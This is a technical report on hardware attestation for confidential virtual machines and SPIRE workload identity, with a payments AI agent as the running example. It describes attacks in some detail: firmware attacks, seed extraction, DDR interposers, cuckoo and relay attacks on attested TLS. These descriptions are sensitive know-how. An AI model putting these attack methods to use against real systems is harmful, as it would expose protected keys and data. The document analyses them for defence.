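SEV-SNP is designed to protect a guest from a hostile hypervisor, but researchers have repeatedly found ways for one to break in. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. The researchers altered the server's start-up firmware, which SEV-SNP does not trust, and changed how the chip routes data internally. When the Secure Processor tried to set up the Reverse Map Table, its writes went to the wrong place, so the table failed to stop the hypervisor from reading and writing the guest's memory. The researchers also forged attestation reports.

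AMD had fixes ready for server manufacturers in late 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes only a possible loss of integrity, a milder account than the researchers' own. It lists the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each processor family. If the SPIRE server doesn't enforce these minimums, a malicious host can keep running the vulnerable firmware. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way for a hypervisor to misdirect the Secure Processor, by making it write values that the attacker has chosen.

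The version check works because AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version. The chip starts with a secret root seed. For firmware version *v*, numbered from 0 to 255, it hashes the seed 255 − *v* times:

seed for version *v* = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root seed)

Firmware version 28 gets a value that the chip has hashed 227 times, and version 29 gets one hashed 226 times. An attacker who controls version 28 can hash its value once more to imitate version 27, but cannot reverse the hash to imitate version 29. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.

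In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware, exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code to run their own program on the Secure Processor, and then attacked the fuses that store the seed. The chip prevents software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. Writing can only turn a 0 into a 1, so they recovered the 256 bits one at a time by writing a 1, restarting the machine and checking whether its signing key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0. With the original seed, an attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions newer than any the machine has run.

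The attack needs only control of the host's software. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack begins with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. Disclosure does little to protect a company worried about its host operator, since nobody can update the permanent start-up code and a stolen seed defeats the version check. The SPIRE server can avoid the problem by refusing all reports from Milan processors.

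### Attacks on the memory wires

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections with cheap equipment if the attacker can open the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Two of the attacks mainly target SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

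| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and wrote SGX memory, and falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Exposed SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |

According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the Battering RAM interposer waits until the machine has finished its start-up checks, then grounds two of the wires that carry memory addresses. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cell, so the attacker can use one to copy or replace ciphertext that belongs to the other. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues at Birmingham, gives a similar cost of less than 50 euros.

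WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. The memory controller always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. Software that signs with an elliptic-curve key often looks up values in a small table, in an order that depends on a secret number. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each table entry, matched these to the lookups that followed, and worked out the secret number. They obtained an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

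TEE.fail tests its attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. The Intel machine was fully up to date, and its attestation status gave a verifier no warning. On the AMD machine, the attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running in a confidential guest. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the memory bus. The key for `/ai/payments` is typically an elliptic-curve key that signs every new TLS connection, so it is the kind of key this attack can steal.

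TEE.fail also requires control of the host's kernel, to direct the target data to the memory module with the interposer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers suggested that rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and police could get the brief access needed, as could someone who tampers with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

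### What a forged report would mean for SPIRE

Forging a report, unlike stealing the payments key, doesn't require access to the payments server. An attacker could buy a similar server, extract its attestation key at home and generate an ordinary key pair on a laptop. The attacker would then write a report containing the payments image's launch digest and a hash computed over the laptop's public key and the SPIRE server's nonce, and sign it with the stolen attestation key. If the SPIRE server accepts any genuine processor, every check succeeds and the laptop receives an SVID for `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments`.

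The attack works even if no confidential guest exists, and the attacker doesn't need root on any of the company's machines. A badly configured hardware check can therefore admit someone whom a check of an ordinary AWS identity document would have kept out. The company should keep its existing node checks, add the hardware report to them, and accept reports only from machines it expects.

Chuang and colleagues recommend approving individual processors that are in secure locations, or verifying that a machine is in a trusted cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the second idea by providing assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre.

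### When the manufacturers' answer is enough

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are outside the protection they offer. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives some protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM, and advised relying parties to find out who physically protects the machines they trust. AMD (2025) announced no fixes in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

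In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another problem that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD supplied updates even though it called the problem outside its threat model.

Asad and colleagues set out the assumption behind this. A cloud provider usually runs both the hypervisor and the building, and SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the provider can be trusted with the building but not with the hypervisor. This fits many real threats. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can reach thousands of hypervisors from another country but cannot physically touch the servers' memory modules. A large provider can also supervise its technicians and record who opens each server.

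The manufacturers' answer is therefore good enough for the company if it mainly fears remote intruders, other customers or the provider's software administrators, and if the SPIRE server rejects reports from machines outside the provider's buildings. It is inadequate if the company fears the provider itself or if the payments guest runs in a supplier's office. It fails completely for networks that anyone with a valid report can join. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator on one such network, BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

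### Performance and operating costs

Sharma puts remote attestation at more than 200 milliseconds per round trip, but this is only a rough guide because the paper left tests on production SEV-SNP hardware to future work. At 200 milliseconds, attesting once takes less than 0.01% of the running time of a guest that runs for an hour, and about 0.7% for an AI agent that runs for 30 seconds. Starting a new guest will probably take longer than attesting it. Sharma's design attests every 60 seconds and reuses the result in between, which takes about 0.3% of the running time. Attesting before every payment would add the full delay to each one.

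Dedicated circuits encrypt the memory, but requests to the hypervisor take more work than in an ordinary virtual machine. The guest has to copy each request into a shared page, hand over control and check the reply where it can. This will slow a busy database more than the payments AI agent, which spends much of its time waiting for a language model to answer.

Operating the system is likely to be the larger burden. To predict the launch digest, the company has to build its image so that the same source always produces the same bytes. A timestamp in one file is enough to make a genuine guest fail. Each new kernel or release of the AI agent also changes the digest. With SEV-SNP, the company can sign a statement of the expected digest and have the server check who signed it, so the server doesn't need a list of every approved image. The Secure Processor also will not finish launching an image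 that doesn't match its statement.

Firmware needs similar attention. AMD published SEV-SNP security bulletins in April, May and August 2026. The May bulletin (AMD, 2026) described a flaw that might let a host administrator run code on the Secure Processor. After each bulletin, the company has to confirm that the provider has installed the update and then raise the minimum firmware version on the SPIRE server. Raising the minimum too early stops the company's own guests from joining, but until it is raised, the server continues to accept reports from machines with a publicly known flaw.

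## Tying an attestation to the right machine, key and connection

A verifier can check every signature on an attestation report, find the approved measurements in it and still be dealing with the wrong machine. An attacker can cause this without stealing an attestation key, by passing off a genuine report from an uncompromised machine as a report about a different one.

### The cuckoo attack

Suppose malware controls `payments-host-1`, and a verifier requests a TPM quote from that server. A quote from the server's own TPM would reveal the altered kernel, so the malware forwards the verifier's nonce to a clean computer that the attacker owns. That computer's TPM signs the nonce together with approved register values. The malware returns this quote, and the verifier accepts `payments-host-1` as clean.

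Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. It works because an endorsement key's certificate doesn't show which computer contains the TPM. Parno wrote the verifier's reasoning as six logical rules and traced the problem to the last one:

CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

The verifier accepts that computer *c* contains TPM *t* if *c* reports that it does. If malware makes a false report, the rules imply that the same computer is both trusted and untrusted.

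Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't help, because the attacker has physical possession of the other TPM and can extract its key in advance. Malware on the computer can then use the key to imitate that TPM locally. Timing the reply doesn't help either. TPMs at the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times, so the extra delay of reaching a distant TPM would be hard to detect.

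Parno concluded that somebody or something other than the computer has to confirm the TPM's location. A manufacturer could add a dedicated port that connects directly to the TPM, or print a hash of the TPM's key on the case. A trusted third party could also sign a certificate that links the TPM to a particular machine.

The company's device certificates are of this last kind. SPIRE's TPM plugin requires one, and the attacker's TPM at home doesn't have one, so forwarding the challenge there fails. But Parno points out that whoever issues the certificate then faces the same problem. If the company enrols `payments-host-1` by asking its operating system for the TPM's key, malware already on the server can submit the key of the attacker's TPM, and the company would certify the wrong TPM.

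To prevent this, the company should record each server's endorsement key while a technician is at the machine and has booted it from trusted media. Later, it should sign a device certificate only if the device key is in the TPM whose endorsement key it recorded. If it also runs Keylime, it should check that Keylime and SPIRE have recorded the same endorsement key for each server. Otherwise the attacker could use the real TPM to prove the server's identity to SPIRE and their own TPM to report on its software to Keylime.

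### Attestation inside a TLS connection

Network connections to confidential virtual machines have a similar weakness. Suppose the company runs its own language model in a confidential virtual machine, and the payments AI agent should send invoices only to the approved image. The AI agent needs a launch report from the virtual machine and an encrypted connection to that same machine.

Attested TLS is a family of protocols that combine the two. The IETF draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) classifies them by whether attestation happens before, during or after the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two programs agree on keys. The handshake has four steps that matter here:

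1. The client sends a random nonce and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server sends its own half. Both ends can now compute a shared secret, but the client doesn't yet know who is at the other end.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far and a closing check.
4. Both ends derive the keys for application data from the shared secret and all the messages up to that closing check.

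In the designs that attest during the handshake, the server sends its report in step 3.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and an IETF draft that attests during it. In both, the attestation evidence replaces the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

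An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software under hardware protection. The client still receives a genuine report that describes the machine it has reached. But the protocol lacks server authentication, which would guarantee that the client has reached the server it intended.

This is harmful because protected machines don't always keep their secrets. An attacker could divert the payments AI agent's connection to a server in their own building and read the invoices with a memory interposer. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised machine anywhere could undermine all attested TLS connections. The remedy is to check the server's name as usual and check the attestation as well.

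### Relay to a machine with no valid report

In a relay attack, the client's connection ends at a machine that did not produce the evidence and may have no hardware protection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks in protocols that attest during the handshake. They started from a model in which the diversion problem was already fixed. They used ProVerif, which treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches a model of the protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. For some designs, they also gave the attacker the private key the server uses in the TLS handshake, but the processor's attestation key stayed secret throughout.

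They tested this property:

ClientX(*ev*, *x*) ∧ ServerX(*ev*, *y*) → *x* = *y*

If a client accepts evidence *ev* in a session with secret *x*, and a server produced that evidence in a session with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. This property has three versions, which differ in the secret they use. The weakest uses the secret from step 2 of the handshake, the next uses the key that encrypts the client's final handshake message, and the strongest uses the key for application data. Only the strongest version directly protects the invoices.

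A server can try to tie its report to the connection by including a value from the handshake. The researchers tested four such values:

- the random nonce that every TLS client sends
- a separate nonce for attestation
- the early exporter, which both ends compute from the client's opening message
- the server's public key

They also tested three combinations: the attestation nonce with the exporter, with the public key, and with both. ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven methods. In March, Sardar reported to the IETF's TLS mailing list that none of the methods tested by then satisfied even the weakest version of the property.

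The first three values fail because they all come from the client's opening message, which an attacker in the middle can forward to a genuine server. Including the server's public key stops this, because the attacker would need the matching private key to sign the handshake with the client. If that key has leaked, the attacker can sign the handshake and present the genuine server's report.

A report sent during the handshake also cannot contain a value derived from the application key. That key depends on all the messages up to the server's closing check, including the one that carries the report, so the server cannot compute the key until the report is complete.

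The models cover connections in which only the server authenticates. The researchers make no claims about mutual TLS.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected systems

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. *CVE-2026-33697*, published in March 2026, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI on both AMD and Intel processors. Cocos AI runs AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. In these versions, the attestation report contains the server's public key but nothing that ties the report to the TLS channel.

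*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists further systems with the same weakness. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its demonstration code in July. Privasys, which makes an operating system for protected environments, published several advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) rates the flaw in that operating system as critical and lists tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 as the first fixed versions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) describes a matching flaw in Privasys's client software before version 0.5.0.

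The status of Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems, is less clear. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 has a fix, but Sardar and colleagues still described Contrast as vulnerable in September. They said the same of Meta's system, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as Private Processing for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that system without finding the relay attacks. According to Sardar's message, the review did not use formal methods.

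Some of the later flaws were ordinary programming errors, which can make even a sound protocol ineffective. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could skip the comparison of the binding value and accept an AMD report in which that field was empty.

### How an attacker could get the server's key

The severity of the relay attack depends largely on how easily a server's TLS key can leak. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* states that an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to get the key. Sardar and colleagues reject the physical access condition. They add that poor random numbers may make a key predictable, and cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Their slides also mention server code bugs and keys that someone else supplies to the server while it runs. OffSeq's condition is too narrow,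 because an ordinary memory flaw in a server program, like the one in Kolga and Albers' scenario, would be enough to leak the key.

The relay attack removes much of the extra protection that operators expected from the attestation report. It doesn't make attested TLS less secure than ordinary TLS, where a stolen key also lets an attacker impersonate a server.

Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for FABRICKED and no score for TEE.fail. These scores are a poor basis for comparison. TEE.fail can forge the reports that attested TLS depends on, but it has no score because manufacturers exclude physical attacks.

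### Whether attestation itself is broken

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation still work as designed. Van Lare is an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the research supports this view. The researchers assumed sound hardware in their ProVerif models, and their attacks use genuine attestation reports.

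Van Lare recommends attesting each virtual machine before any application connection exists, and giving a secret only to those that pass. The machines then use the secret to authenticate their connections, which an impostor without it cannot do. This works as long as the secret stays inside the virtual machine, but a memory flaw that leaks a TLS key could also leak the secret.

### Repairing attested TLS

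The alternative is to attest after the handshake. Both ends then derive a value, called an exporter, from their session's secrets, and the server requests a report that contains it. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the genuine server. The two sessions have different exporters, so a report made for one doesn't match the other, even if the server's TLS key has leaked.

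This repair relies on trustworthy software in the virtual machine. AMD's firmware signs whatever value the guest supplies without interpreting it, so an attacker with root in the genuine guest could request a report containing the exporter value of any session.

The IETF's SEAT working group works on combining attestation with TLS. Its charter requires it to tie evidence to the connection, but forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives its keys. Sardar and colleagues have proposed a fix within the handshake that satisfies the middle version of their property, but it changes the server's signature message, which seems to put it outside the charter.

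Two main designs have competed in the group. Yaron Sheffer, who reviewed AIMS, co-wrote the one that attests during the handshake. In March, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues described a new binding value in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*. As the charter demands, it no longer depends on TLS's key derivation. Sardar and colleagues object that the value contains no secret shared by the two ends, so relay attacks remain possible. They also argue that long connections need repeated attestation after the handshake anyway, so the earlier check is an unnecessary complication. The IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* notes record that only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll in March had read the latest draft.

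Sardar also co-wrote the rival design, which attests after the handshake. In March, its designers, signing their slides as Usama and Tiru (2026), asked the group to consider adopting it while they were still refining its formal analysis. The design also has a practical gap, because the connection is ready for use before the report arrives. According to November 2025 notes from the IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation check has passed. If the payments AI agent sends an invoice in that interval, a failed check comes too late to stop it.

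*TLSLatch* (September 2026) instead attests the server's half of the key exchange. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the report shows this half came from inside the protected environment. Only a party with the secret behind one of the two halves can compute the session's keys, so a machine elsewhere cannot take over the connection by presenting another machine's report. The client still checks the server's certificate separately. The operator doesn't have to change the application or its TLS library.

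### Relayed reports and SPIRE

The joining procedure for a confidential virtual machine puts the SPIRE server's nonce and the node agent's public key into the attestation report, much as Contrast did. An attacker could forward the nonce to a genuine guest and obtain a valid report. But the SPIRE server would issue a certificate for the public key in that report, and the attacker couldn't use the certificate without the guest's private key. An attacker who has stolen that key can already use the guest's own certificate, so relaying the report gains them little.

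SPIFFE names also prevent diversion. If the payments AI agent requires a certificate for `spiffe://example.org/model`, another organisation's virtual machine with the same image will fail the check, because the company's authority never issued it a certificate for that name. The AI agent should never accept a launch report in place of the name. If it requires both, it must confirm that the report and the certificate belong to the same endpoint.

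### Trusting the issuer or checking the evidence

An SVID normally carries no evidence, so the ledger relies on the SPIRE server's earlier check, as in RFC 9334's passport model. Under the background-check model, the ledger would receive the evidence and have it verified. Cocos AI uses a version of this model in which the client verifies the evidence locally against a policy file.

| | Passport: an ordinary SVID | Background check: evidence sent to the ledger |
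|---|---|---|
| Who needs the list of approved images | The SPIRE server | The ledger or its verifier |
| What a compromised SPIRE server can do | Issue any name in the trust domain | Issue any name, but not forge hardware evidence |
| Age of the hardware check | Possibly much older than the SVID | As recent as the connection or request, if the evidence is fresh |
| What the ledger learns about the machine | Nothing directly | Details such as firmware versions and measurements |

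An SVID can be much newer than the attestation it depends on. A node agent can renew its own credential without attesting again, so an SVID issued ten minutes ago may depend on a launch report from last month. The company can limit the report's age by requiring the node agent to attest again at regular intervals.

Sending evidence to relying parties makes them less dependent on the SPIRE server but gives each more to maintain. If 30 services check launch digests themselves, each new release of the payments image requires 30 policy updates. A shared verifier reduces this to one, but becomes another central system that everyone has to trust. Relying parties also need to know which processors belong to the company. Sardar and colleagues list this among the main questions raised in the SEAT discussions.

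The passport model is usually better for the company's own ledger, because the ledger already trusts the SPIRE server for every name, and the payments entry can require the approved launch digest. A bank outside the company has more reason to have its gateway request the evidence, because the bank doesn't control that entry.

### Measurements in the workload token

Several drafts would add attestation to WIMSE credentials. The IETF draft *TWI WIMSE-CREDS Profile* (2026) is closest to SPIRE's approach, because it requires a confidential workload to pass remote attestation before it receives ordinary credentials.

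Liu, Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)*, would put the result of the check in the token itself. For the payments AI agent, the main fields might be:

```
sub:                  spiffe://example.org/ai/payments
attested_environment: true
tee_type:             intel-tdx
measurements:         four registers and their hash algorithm
evidence_ref:         https://evidence.example.org/4120
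```

For a routine request, the ledger would compare the measurements with its own policy, which the authors expect to take less than a millisecond. For a financial transaction, they recommend that the ledger also fetch the full evidence from the address in the last field and verify the hardware's signature.

The routine check still works like a passport. The ledger receives the measurements but relies solely on the token issuer's signature as proof that they are genuine. Liu and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, acknowledge that they define no cryptographic link between the workload's key and the measurements, so the ledger relies on the issuer to confirm that the key came from the measured environment. Without that link, an attacker could hold the key on one machine while the measurements describe another. The draft also leaves the measurement format for AMD's SEV-SNP undefined. The draft's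 first version expired on 26 September 2026.

### Evidence in HTTP headers

Reddy and Ritz (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, start from a different problem. If a proxy stands between the payments AI agent and the ledger, evidence tied to the AI agent's TLS connection reaches only the proxy. They propose two HTTP headers that travel with the request, one for evidence and one for a verifier's result, so the draft supports both of RFC 9334's models. With the evidence header, a payment request would work like this:

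1. The payments AI agent creates a unique number for the request and has the hardware sign evidence that contains this number and the AI agent's public key.
2. It signs a short-lived proof token containing the same number and the ledger's address, using the matching private key.
3. It sends the evidence, the proof token and its workload token to the ledger through the proxy.
4. The ledger checks the two tokens, then gives the evidence, the number and the public key to a verifier.
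5. The verifier confirms that the number and key match those in the evidence, and the ledger applies its policy to the result.

A ledger whose policy requires attestation must reject requests that lack a valid header. Otherwise, a malicious proxy could evade the check by removing the header.

Reddy presented the draft in Vienna in July. According to IETF notes, Sardar objected that the evidence had to be connected to the session and pointed to the CVE. Reddy replied that each request has a unique number, which ties the evidence to the request. Another participant said that attesting a platform and a key together was complicated or impossible.

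Reddy's answer prevents simple replay, provided the ledger rejects numbers it has already received. It is less convincing if the AI agent's private key has leaked. An attacker with that key who also controls the proxy could hold back a genuine request, then sign a new proof token with the same number and send the ledger a different payment, and the evidence would still match. To make such a leak less likely, the draft requires the evidence to describe how the workload protects its key, but the attestation standard it builds on has no standardised claims for this.

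The design also needs new evidence for every request. Sharma puts each attestation at roughly 200 milliseconds, a delay that is acceptable for paying invoices but not for a service that handles thousands of requests a second.

As of June, neither the Alibaba proposal nor the header proposal was a working-group document. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed both only as related drafts by individuals. The first version of the header proposal expires on 9 December 2026.
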